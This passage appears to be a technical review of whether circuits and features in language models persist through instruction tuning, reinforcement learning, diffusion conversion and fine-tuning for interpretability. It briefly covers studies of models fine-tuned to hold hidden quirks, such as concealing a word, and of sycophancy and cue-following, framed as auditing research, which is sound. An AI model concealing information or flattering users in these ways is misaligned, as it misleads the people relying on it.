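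In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues compared base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B. They stated a falsehood in the prompt, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and then had the model complete "Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The base models repeated the falsehood 65% to 87% of the time, compared with 22% to 37% for the instruct models.

The circuits changed much less than the behaviour. Of the ten most important heads in each base model, eight or nine were also in the instruct model's top ten. Of the top 50 edges, between 28 and 38 matched. Only two or three heads per model family switched between favouring the prompt and favouring memory. The researchers concluded that instruction tuning had reweighted an existing circuit, and predicted that interpretability tools calibrated on a base model would work on its instruct version. The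 prediction is untested, because they left patching between the two models for future work.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, traced a circuit through the stages of this training. They studied why models abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a cue such as "I think the answer is B." In instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, they reset eight heads to their activity on the same question without the cue. This reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers, pooled over four types of cue, while resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In a larger Qwen model, the effect was spread over more heads.

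To test whether training had built this circuit, the researchers copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads into the instruct model, which still changed its answers to follow cues about as often as before. They also fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained cues. In chat format, the resulting model followed cues at least as often as one trained on 939,000 examples, and the eight heads found in Meta's instruct model accounted for 54% to 73% of the changed answers. The base model apparently already had the mechanism, and a small amount of training activated it.

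The final reinforcement learning stage made the models more sensitive to cues. Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the checkpoints from before and after this stage. When the cue was a suggested answer, the swap moved each checkpoint's sensitivity 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. One control initially failed a test they had set in advance, because swapping random sets of layers had nearly as large an effect when the sets included one particular later layer. New random sets without that layer moved sensitivity less than 30% of the way. The researchers claim only that post-training did not build the circuit they identified, and most of their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions.

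Their work also shows that prompt format can distort a comparison between base and instruction-tuned models. Four of the six base models rarely answered correctly in chat format, which they had not been trained to use, so they had few correct answers that a cue could change. In this format, instruction tuning seemed to make four models more susceptible to cues. In plain text, which works for both kinds of model, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four. A mechanism can similarly look absent from an original model simply because the test prompts suit only the variant.

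More specialised training can preserve a circuit's overall structure but change its details. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compares how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Foundation-Sec, a cybersecurity model with the same architecture, decide whether to block commands written in PowerShell, a scripting language. Both models used the same early detector and combined the evidence in the same late layer, but a different head dominated that layer in each model. Foundation-Sec had also learned to associate certain full-length PowerShell terms with blocking. An auditor who had studied only the Llama model would have known the circuit's overall structure but missed this learned association.

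### Converting a model to diffusion

The clearest counterexample comes from changing how the model generates text. An ordinary language model is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the context on both sides. Training a masked diffusion model from scratch is expensive, so developers sometimes convert an autoregressive model into one by training it further.

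Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied two such conversions, Qwen2.5-7B to Dream and LLaMA-2-7B to DiffuLLaMA. Two of their four tasks, indirect object identification (IOI) and "greater than", can be solved from the preceding text. In "greater than", the model must give a year later than one already mentioned. In Countdown, it must write an arithmetic expression that uses given numbers to reach a target, so early choices have to suit the end result. In infilling, it must supply a missing phrase that fits the text on both sides.

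For each task, the study used 500 examples that both models in a pair answered correctly and kept the 1,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores in each model. The table shows roughly how many of those edges the two models shared and the average layer where the important activity occurred.

| Task | Shared edges, Qwen → Dream | Average layer | Shared edges, LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
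| IOI | 320 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 160 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Greater than | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 100 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 60 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 370 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Part of the IOI circuit survived and was important for accuracy. Ablating the shared edges cut accuracy to 28%, while ablating the same number of randomly chosen unshared edges left it at 92%. For Countdown, the conversion produced a largely new circuit near the start of the network. Ablating the important early components reduced a diffusion model's accuracy from 91% to 35%, while the control ablations left it at 89%.

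Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves circuits for tasks that depend on the preceding text and rebuilds them for tasks that depend on the whole sequence. The change in depth fits this conclusion well in both model families. The edge counts fit less well, because Qwen and Dream shared more edges for infilling than for IOI, and DiffuLLaMA kept few of LLaMA's edges on any task. The counts are also sensitive to how the corrupted IOI sentences are created. A different method raised the overlap to about 560 edges but hardly changed the average layers.

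Even where the edges survived, the components' roles may have changed. In Qwen, the outputs of several of the most important heads for IOI aligned strongly with tokens for people's names. Dream's important components were less specific, and some aligned with other proper nouns. Kong and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, because comparing a component's output with the vocabulary doesn't show how later layers use it.

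### How much of the difference is noise?

Since circuit searches vary even within one model, the relevant comparison is with the differences that appear without any fine-tuning.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that when a task's wording, complexity or subject matter changed, the circuits found in the same model shared roughly 46% to 80% of their edges on average. The base and instruct models in *Rewired or Gated?* shared 56% to 76% of their top 50 edges. The two studies used different tasks and kept different numbers of edges, so the ranges aren't strictly comparable, but edge differences of that size can occur without fine-tuning having rewired anything.

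*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, in which a number in the prompt pulls a model's estimate towards it. Base and instruct models shared slightly fewer of their top edges than the circuits for high and low anchors did within one model, so instruction tuning made only a little more difference than changing the kind of anchor.

The number of top-ranked edges compared also matters. In *Rewired or Gated?*, each base model shared eight of its top 10 edges with its instruct version, but only between 52% and 64% of its top 1,000. The researchers set their cut-off at 50 in advance, so they could not pick one to suit the result, but a different cut-off would still have suggested more or less rewiring.

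Noise in the circuit search may also explain some of the largest changes. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) examines circuits for "us versus them" bias, each made up of 300 edges. Fine-tuning on Shakespeare preserved about 90% of the circuit edges in GPT-2 small but only 2% of those in Llama-2's circuit for sentences about an in-group. After fine-tuning on a different dataset, Llama-3 kept none of the edges in its in-group circuit but 84% of those in its circuit for in-group and out-group sentences combined. It would be odd for training to replace the in-group circuit completely and leave the combined one mostly intact. A ranking of edges that is sensitive to the choice of prompts could account for at least part of the discrepancy.

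*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that component-level circuits in the same model overlap heavily even when the tasks are unrelated. With EAP-IG, the circuits for IOI and Boolean logic in a Gemma-2 model were identical. High component overlap between a base model and its fine-tuned version is therefore weak evidence that a particular mechanism has survived.

Individual neurons are more specific to a task, and they seem to stay in a circuit less often after fine-tuning. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports circuits of 200 neurons for refusing requests, naming capitals and matching verbs to subjects. The base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B shared only 8.5% to 29% of these neurons, although the circuits remained concentrated in the last few layers. That overlap is still far above chance, since two random sets of 200 neurons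 in the Llama model would share fewer than one on average. Without a repeated search in the same model, it's unclear how many neurons differ because of fine-tuning and how many differ because the ranking is unstable.

### What predicts whether a circuit survives?

Two differences between the studies could explain why LLaMA-7B kept its circuit while Pythia's edges changed a lot. The most intuitive is that LLaMA-7B could already track boxes, while Pythia had to learn its mathematical problems. But Prakash and colleagues' models were also fine-tuned on something other than the test task, while Wang, Hu and colleagues' models were fine-tuned on the task itself. Training directly on a task could change the edges however well the model performed it beforehand.

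Chen and colleagues provide more useful evidence because they varied initial ability within one set-up. Circuits changed less when the model had already mastered the task, but they still changed considerably, even when its initial accuracy was 100%. The diffusion results fit the same pattern. Before conversion, Qwen and LLaMA got about 95% of IOI and "greater than" examples right, but only about a quarter of the Countdown problems. Kong and colleagues attribute the new Countdown circuit to the need for planning across the whole sequence, but the original models' weakness at the task could also explain it.

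Evidence is mixed on whether the training method affects how much circuits change. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions. The researchers found circuits by learning which heads had to change to produce a different answer. The supervised model's circuit included 52% of the heads in the original circuit, and the reinforcement learning model's included 68%. They suggest that this helps explain why reinforcement learning tends to preserve older abilities better.

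The comparison is not clean, because the researchers applied reinforcement learning to the model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and so compared one stage of training with two. The circuits were also very large. The original contained 297 of the model's 576 heads, so a random selection of the same size would include about half of that circuit's heads. After correcting for chance, the overlap with the original circuit is about 0.14 for the supervised model and 0.34 for the reinforcement learning model, where 0 is chance and 1 is the greatest possible overlap. The gap remains, but much of the raw overlap in both models is expected by chance.

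Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, found almost no difference between fine-tuning methods. To study what makes models follow the prompt when it contradicts their memory, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct separately with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In each trained model they checked, they ablated all 336 attention heads one at a time and listed the eight with the largest effects. With every method, at least seven of those eight were also among the starting model's top eight.

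This overlap is more convincing than most because, in a control, the eight most important heads for recalling facts from memory included none of the heads for following the prompt. Gupta and Gupta also computed a direction in the starting model's activity that separated following the prompt from relying on memory. When they subtracted it from the DPO model's activity, that model followed the prompt 43% of the time, compared with 70% when they subtracted a random direction. An intervention designed for the starting model thus also worked on the fine-tuned one. The difference from Rojas Nunez and colleagues' results could come from the task or from the circuit search, since a short list of strong heads is probably more stable than a list of half the heads in the model.

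How much a model's behaviour changes is a poor predictor of how much its circuits change. On data like its training examples, DPO raised the rate of following the prompt from 59% to 96%, but the important heads stayed the same. Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that their reinforcement learning model kept more of the original circuit than their supervised model did, even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's.

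Changes to the weights may be more informative. Wang, Hu and colleagues compared several parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods and found that the one that trained the fewest parameters changed circuits least. Yet they found similar circuit changes with LoRA and full fine-tuning, and Goat and FLoat retained almost equal shares of their accuracy with LLaMA's circuit. Very small updates may also leave behaviour unchanged. In one 70-billion-parameter model studied by Gupta, Zhang and Jin, reinforcement learning changed the weights 45 times less than in its 8-billion-parameter counterpart, and the larger model's sensitivity to cues did not change. This result is little evidence of what a larger update would have done.

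The last candidate is the training objective. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning have different objectives, but the resulting models all still predict text from left to right, and circuits often survived the training. The conversion to diffusion let the model use later text as well, and some circuits moved to entirely different layers. Circuit changes may therefore depend more on what information the model can use than on how training scores it. Kong and colleagues caution that the objective, training data and generation method all changed together, so they could not isolate the cause.

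Fine-tuning for legibility has some of the features that help circuits survive. It usually starts with a model that already has the relevant skills, and it often continues ordinary next-token training on general text. But unlike the training in this section, it also removes a component, such as LayerNorm, or penalises the connections between parts. A penalty on connections is a particular concern because it directly pushes the model to reroute information, and edges are already among the least stable parts of a circuit.

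## What do feature comparisons between a model and its fine-tune show?

A circuit search covers one task at a time, and its result can change with the prompts. Comparing features gives a broader view, because a single set of features is meant to describe everything a layer represents. Researchers can train an SAE on one model and test it on the other, or train a crosscoder on both. The evidence is again indirect, because developers fine-tuned these models to chat, reason or perform a task, not to make them easier to interpret.

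### Testing one model's SAE inside the other

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features to produce x̂, an approximation of x. To test whether a base model's features also describe its fine-tuned version, researchers:

1. train an SAE on the activity of one layer in the base model
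2. run the fine-tuned model on text, replace x with x̂ at the same layer, and let the later layers continue from there
3. subtract the model's normal loss from its loss with the SAE inserted
4. repeat the measurement with an SAE trained on the fine-tuned model itself.

The last step matters because an SAE usually adds some loss even in the model it was trained on. If both SAEs add about the same loss in the fine-tuned model, the base model's features describe that model about as well as its own features do.

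Early results in 2024 showed that SAEs trained on base models largely transfer to fine-tuned ones, as *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) noted. In Mistral-7B's chat model, the base model's SAE added 0.10 to the loss, compared with 0.08 for the chat model's own SAE. The reverse direction is more relevant to interpretability-tuned variants because it applies features learned from the altered model to the original, but it worked less well. The chat model's SAE added 0.28 to the base model's loss, compared with 0.12 for the base model's own, although it also had fewer features active at a time (72 instead of 95). These figures exclude extremely large activations (fewer than 1% of the total), which the SAEs could not reconstruct in the other model. Transfer failed in the first version of Gemma 2B, where chat tuning had changed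 the weights by an unusually large amount.

A more recent test found that transfer can also depend on the layer, so a good result in the middle of a network doesn't guarantee one near the output. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, trained SAEs on Dream-7B, the diffusion model converted from Qwen, and on its instruction-tuned version. They then inserted both kinds of SAE into the instruction-tuned model at six depths. The two kinds added nearly the same loss at the five depths from layer 1 to layer 23. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base model's SAE did worse, and it added much more loss than the other SAE when the model was responding to instructions.

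Added loss is also an imperfect measure of lost information. In Dream's early layers, inserting an SAE sometimes lowered the loss, even though the reconstruction was only approximate.

### Same features, different activity

An SAE can transfer well even if the two models activate different features on the same text. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and tested them on the corresponding chat models. They measured the share of variation in the models' activity that the SAEs failed to reproduce. Moving from ordinary text to chat data raised that share by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. Most of the loss came from the change in text, which comparing only the two models would not have shown.

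They then ran both models on the same ordinary text and picked out the tokens where the models' activity differed most, which made up 13% to 17% of all tokens, depending on depth. The SAEs still captured much of what was distinctive about the chat model's activity on these tokens. But the overlap between the two models' active features (the number active in both divided by the number active in either) was only 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active features, an overlap of 0.25 means that they share 40.

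Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features activate and adds few new ones. The low overlap comes partly from choosing tokens where the models differed. Good reconstruction also doesn't rule out new features, because an SAE with 65,536 directions may be able to approximate a new one by combining several old ones.

How similar two models appear depends on the measure. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared its activations before and after. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed at 0.96 or above in all three layers tested. But when Chopra passed the same activations through an SAE trained on the starting model, the similarity of the feature strengths fell as low as 0.557.

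Both numbers are easy to misread. A cosine similarity of 0.96 still leaves an angle of about 16 degrees, so two vectors of equal length would differ by 28% of their length. The SAE exaggerates some differences because a small change in activity can push a feature across the threshold at which it counts as active. After training on only 50 examples of calling software tools, feature similarity in the deepest layer tested had fallen to 0.873. Such a drop is weak evidence that a mechanism has changed, unless a plain fine-tuned control shows a smaller drop.

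### Training one crosscoder on both models

Comparing two separately trained SAEs feature by feature is unreliable, because training itself is random. Two SAEs trained on the same Llama 3 8B model with different seeds had only about 30% of their features in common. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one set of features for both models:

1. Both models read the same text, and researchers record their activity at the same layer.
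2. The encoder combines the two activation vectors into one list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on.
3. Each feature has two decoder vectors, one for each model. The crosscoder reconstructs the base model's activity by adding up fⱼ × dⱼ(base) over all features, and the chat model's by adding up fⱼ × dⱼ(chat), plus a constant vector in each case.
4. Training reduces both reconstruction errors while keeping few features active.

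If a feature is useful only for reconstructing the chat model, its base vector should shrink towards zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compare the lengths of the two vectors, written ‖d‖, with this formula:

Δ = ½ × [1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖)]

A feature counts as base-only if Δ is between 0 and 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is between 0.9 and 1. Δ is 0.5 when the feature's base and chat vectors have equal length. If the chat vector has length 1 and the base vector 0.05, Δ is 0.975, so the feature is chat-only. With the same chat vector and a base vector of length 0.5, Δ is 0.75, which falls into none of the three classes.

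Lindsey and colleagues introduced this kind of comparison with Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Of the crosscoder's 1 million features, between 4,000 and 5,000 were specific to each model, and most of these were hard to interpret. Nearly all the shared features pointed in similar directions in both models, but a few thousand did not, and some of those pointed in roughly opposite directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. The formula misses such cases because it compares only the vectors' lengths.

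### Differences that the crosscoder creates

Early crosscoders kept features sparse with an L1 penalty, which charges each feature its strength times the combined length of its two decoder vectors:

penalty = λ × fⱼ × (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

Here λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty during training. Minder and colleagues showed that this penalty can make a feature look specific to the chat model even when both models have it, and identified two ways this happens.

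**Complete shrinkage** occurs when a feature is present in both models but weaker in the base model. Suppose the feature contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activity and 0.1 to the base model's, and the penalty weight λ is 0.3. Representing the chat contribution adds 0.3 to the loss, while leaving it out adds 1² = 1 in squared error, so training keeps it. Representing the base contribution adds 0.03, while leaving it out adds 0.1² = 0.01. The base vector therefore shrinks to zero, although the feature is still present in the base model's activity.

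**Latent decoupling** occurs when the crosscoder describes the same concept with different features in the two models. In the simplest case, it splits one shared feature into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that always activate together. Training does not favor the shared feature, which is the correct description, because the penalty is the same either way: f × (‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(chat)‖) = f × ‖d(base)‖ + f × ‖d(chat)‖.

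Minder and colleagues developed a check called latent scaling, which finds the multiple of a feature's chat vector that best explains the base model's activity and divides it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means both models have it. The check detects shrinkage when applied to the part of the base activity that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and decoupling when applied to the part it did reconstruct.

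In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat models, the L1 crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only features, but most of them failed this check. Most of the chat-only features found with BatchTopK in place of the L1 penalty passed. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text. It does not directly penalize vector length, and it discourages splitting a concept in two because the second feature takes up an extra place among the active features.

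The researchers also tested whether these features accounted for the chat model's behaviour. They added the features to the base model's activity, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the output was from the chat model's usual output. Near the start of a response, adding the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed only 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, a high Δ did not identify the more important features.

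Even the improved method can't distinguish a concept learned during chat tuning from an existing one that now activates in different places. If Galichin and colleagues are right that tuning more often shifts existing concepts than creates new ones, a feature labelled "chat-only" may still have a counterpart in the base model.

### Differences that the crosscoder hides

Crosscoders can also make two models look more alike than they are. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain that a shared feature reduces reconstruction error in both models, while a model-specific feature does so in only one. A shared feature also incurs twice the L1 penalty, but its net benefit is still twice as large if the error reduction exceeds the penalty. When there are too few features to represent everything, training therefore favours shared ones. The model-specific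 features that remain have to activate on more kinds of text to be worth keeping, which makes them harder to interpret.

BatchTopK does not remove this bias. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained crosscoders on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned these model-specific concepts later in training than the shared ones. To counter this, they reserved some features for each model by fixing the other model's decoder vectors at zero. This recovered more of the model-specific concepts, but also wrongly labelled more shared concepts as specific.

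They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, two models with different architectures. The reserved features included several for pro-China narratives in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. With a standard crosscoder, they found only one broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The extra false alarms are probably acceptable in an audit, because researchers can check and dismiss them.

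Feature comparisons are especially likely to miss small changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) studied ten models fine-tuned to have narrow quirks, such as believing a false fact or concealing a particular word. The relevant features were rare and weak, so they hardly affected the reconstruction error. With an added training term for the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activity, the crosscoder found features that influenced the quirks more strongly than those found by existing crosscoders. If a standard crosscoder finds no new features in an interpretability-tuned variant, it may have overlooked them.

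### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A crosscoder can also compare more than two models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical reasoning, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning, using the same data. For each starting model, they trained one crosscoder on all three versions and calculated how much each feature belonged to each version. The score for the supervised model, for example, is:

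‖d(supervised)‖ / (‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(supervised)‖ + ‖d(RL)‖)

A feature of equal length in all three models scores ⅓ for each. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features that belonged mostly to the supervised model, while reinforcement learning produced far fewer of its own. This difference agrees with the evidence that reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's important attention heads. In separate comparisons of each fine-tuned model with its base, the two models shared most features.

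The number of specific features is less trustworthy, because this crosscoder uses the same kind of L1 penalty that Minder and colleagues criticised. The penalty applied equally to both fine-tuned models, so it probably isn't the only cause of the contrast. But it can set weak vectors to zero, which could make a feature that is only modestly weaker in one model look absent from it.

Shi and colleagues also identified 50 features in one model family and 16 in the other that seemed to help reinforcement learning improve performance on unrelated subjects. They tested these features on questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement learning model got right. Strengthening the features let the base models answer between 12.5% and 56% of these questions correctly, depending on the model and the subject. This suggests the base models already had mechanisms that could use the features.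 However, the test is lenient because the base models had got every question wrong, so changing their answers could only raise their scores.

### Traces of the training data

Fine-tuning can also change a model's activity on text unrelated to the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned narrowly, for example to treat false claims about baking as true or to give risky financial advice. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 random web texts, measured the difference in their activity at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the differences over the texts.

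The average difference often revealed what the model had been trained on. When the researchers translated it into tokens, the baking model's difference gave words such as "culinary". When they added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations, the model wrote about the topic it had been trained on in response to unrelated requests. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models. Without them, an agent that could send 50 prompts to both versions succeeded for 39%.

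The researchers suspect that overfitting causes the trace. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always representing baking, whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activity along the average difference with the starting model's activity. Performance on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models, while performance on general web text improved in two. Mixing in general text during fine-tuning removed most of the trace, although it sometimes made the model learn the false facts less well. Ordinary chat tuning, which uses varied data, left little or no detectable trace.

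The researchers didn't test whether fine-tuning for legibility leaves such traces, but their explanation suggests that the training data matters more than the purpose of the fine-tuning. A variant fine-tuned on general web text should have no particular topic to overfit to, but one fine-tuned only on indirect object identification (IOI) sentences might come to represent people's names all the time, and a researcher could mistake that for part of the original model's mechanism.

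Changes made for legibility, such as removing LayerNorm or penalising connections, could leave a different kind of trace. They affect the model on every input, so they might shift its average activations even when the training data is varied. That shift might not correspond to any recognisable topic, so translating it into tokens might reveal nothing. A control model fine-tuned without the legibility change would help isolate the shift.

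### Why shared features don't establish a shared circuit

A feature comparison shows what is present in a layer's activity, but not which earlier parts of the model produced it or which later parts use it. Suppose the original model completes the IOI sentence using both the name to avoid and its position, while the variant uses only the position. If the variant still represents the name, a crosscoder will correctly class both features as shared. The models differ in their later weights, which are not part of the crosscoder's input.

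Suppressing the name feature in each model would weaken the original's preference for "Mary" but leave the variant's unchanged, revealing the difference. Such a difference is realistic because Wang, Hu and colleagues found that edges changed more than nodes when they tracked circuits through fine-tuning.

*A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) illustrates the same gap between what a model represents and how it uses those representations. Rotating a model's activation vectors preserves the distance between any two of them, so a comparison based on those distances would show no change. But the model's behaviour can change because the later layers receive the vectors in a different orientation.

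Researchers can also compare the connections between features by drawing graphs of how features affect one another, but these graphs vary with the SAE too. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports how well a graph based on one SAE could be translated into the features of another trained with a different seed. The translation reproduced only about 25% of the graph's squared strength when each feature could correspond to one feature in the other SAE, and 57% when it could correspond to a combination of up to 32. A mismatch between the original model's graph and the variant's therefore means little without a similar comparison between seeds.

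Interventions are better evidence that two models use a feature in the same way. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that made Llama sycophantic and used their crosscoder's shared features to translate it into Qwen's activations. Adding the translated direction made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way, despite the models' different architectures. This shows that the direction had similar effects in both models, but not that the models normally produce sycophancy through the same mechanism. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also consider it an open question whether the differences crosscoders find reflect different mechanisms or only different representations.

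## Does fine-tuning a model to be easier to read keep its mechanisms?

In two lines of research, researchers have fine-tuned language models to make them easier to interpret and compared them with the originals. Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 left much of the model's internal structure intact but disabled neurons that depended on LayerNorm. Making attention sparse hardly affected the loss, but on two tasks only 40% to 50% of the most important heads stayed the same. This evidence is direct because both changes were made for interpretability, but it is limited because neither line of research included a test of a complete circuit in both the original and the fine-tuned model.

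### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Heimersheim replaced LayerNorm's σ, which differs from token to token, with a constant, its average over a sample of text. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method from GPT-2 small to all four GPT-2 models. They call the replacement FakeLN:

FakeLN(x) = γ(x − μ)/σ̄ + β

Here σ̄ is the same for every token, while μ, γ and β work as before. The operation is now linear, so one component's output no longer changes how the others' outputs are scaled.

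The change looks minor because σ is similar for most tokens, although it is much larger for the first token in a text and for end-of-text markers. But when Heimersheim fixed every scale at once, the model broke and further training could not repair it. Fixing the scales gradually worked. The loss jumped after some removals, occasionally to about 20, and then recovered. Baroni and colleagues used this order:

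1. Fine-tune the unaltered model briefly.
2. Fix the scale before the MLP in the first block, train for a few steps, then move on to the next block.
3. Go through the blocks again for the scale that feeds the attention queries and keys, and once more for the scale that feeds the values, the vectors whose contents heads copy.
4. Fix the final scale, which applies just before the logits, and keep training.

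The researchers removed the last LayerNorm from GPT-2 small at step 104 of 300. They also added a penalty for differences in σ between tokens, which made training more stable. They fine-tuned a control model for the same number of steps at the same learning rates, but kept its LayerNorm and left out the penalty.

The table gives the cross-entropy loss on OpenWebText, which was used for fine-tuning, and on a filtered version of the Pile, a more varied collection of text.

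| GPT-2 model | OpenWebText: original | Control | LayerNorm-free | Filtered Pile: original | Control | LayerNorm-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

On OpenWebText, the LayerNorm-free models did better than the originals, but only because they had trained further on that dataset. Their loss was 0.01 to 0.07 higher than the controls'. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap, so LayerNorm seems to make a small contribution that training cannot replace. Heimersheim estimated that shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million would produce a gap of about 0.05. On the Pile, the loss of GPT-2 large rose by 0.08 after LayerNorm was removed, but the control's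 rose by 0.07, so most of the increase came from fine-tuning.

These averages don't show how badly the variant can fail on unusual inputs. On the unfiltered Pile, the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, although their median losses were close. Three of the 10,000 samples caused the difference. They contained characters such as tabs and form feeds in combinations missing from the fine-tuning data, and the loss on single tokens reached the millions. This probably happened because LayerNorm limits how extreme the logits can become and a fixed scale does not. A safety audit that relied on this variant could badly misjudge how the original handles strange text.

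### Which internals stayed the same?

Baroni and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 480 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts. They patched the residual stream before each block, one position at a time, to map the location of the information that determines the answer. The maps looked very similar in the original, the control and the LayerNorm-free model.

This evidence is encouraging but coarse. The maps show when information moves from the second "John" to the end of the sentence, but not which heads move it, or whether those heads pass on the name to avoid or that name's position.

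The researchers also examined direct logit attribution, which quickly estimates how much a component raises a token's logit. It divides the component's output by LayerNorm's σ from the ordinary run, then multiplies the result by the token's output weights. Measuring the true direct effect requires subtracting the component's output from the final vector and recomputing σ.

A head's estimated direct effect can differ considerably from its true direct effect. Suppose the score for "Mary" is 50 before it is divided by σ, σ is 10, and one head contributes 10 of the 50. The head's estimated direct effect is 10/10 = 1 logit. If subtracting the head's output lowers σ to 8, the logit for "Mary" is 50/10 = 5 with the head and 40/8 = 5 without it, so the true direct effect is zero.

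On average, the estimates for attention heads were off by 49% of the true effect in the original GPT-2 small, 58% in the control and zero in the LayerNorm-free model. The variant is therefore easier to analyse, but this isn't evidence of transfer, because the error must be zero whenever the scale is constant, whatever the heads do. A test of transfer would compare each head's true direct effect in the variant with the same head's effect in the original. Baroni and colleagues measured these effects in all three models but didn't compare the heads across models.

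Removing LayerNorm did not help with every method. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate activation patching, was no more accurate in the LayerNorm-free model, although researchers had long blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors.

Removing LayerNorm clearly changed some internals. In the ordinary GPT-2 medium and its control, the length of the first token's vector grows from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, far above that of other tokens. In the LayerNorm-free model, it stays between about 300 and 500 throughout. The penalty on differences in σ encourages this change, but Baroni and colleagues also saw it in runs without the penalty.

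Attention to the first token changed less. Many heads put a large share of their attention on that token, a pattern called an attention sink. This seems to limit how much information they mix between tokens. The share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell from 55.3% in the original to 45.3% in the LayerNorm-free model. Baroni and colleagues did not report this figure for the control, so some of the drop could come from fine-tuning alone. Someone who studied only the variant would find many attention sinks but no unusually long first-token vector, and might wrongly conclude that the two are unrelated in GPT-2.

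### Confidence neurons

The clearest failure of transfer involves neurons that make a model less certain without changing which token it prefers. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes them in GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B. They work through the final LayerNorm:

1. The neuron adds a long vector to the residual stream, in a direction that the output weights almost ignore. This barely changes any logit directly.
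2. The added vector raises σ.
3. The final LayerNorm divides everything by this larger σ, which shrinks all the logits in proportion.
4. The probabilities of the possible next tokens move closer together.

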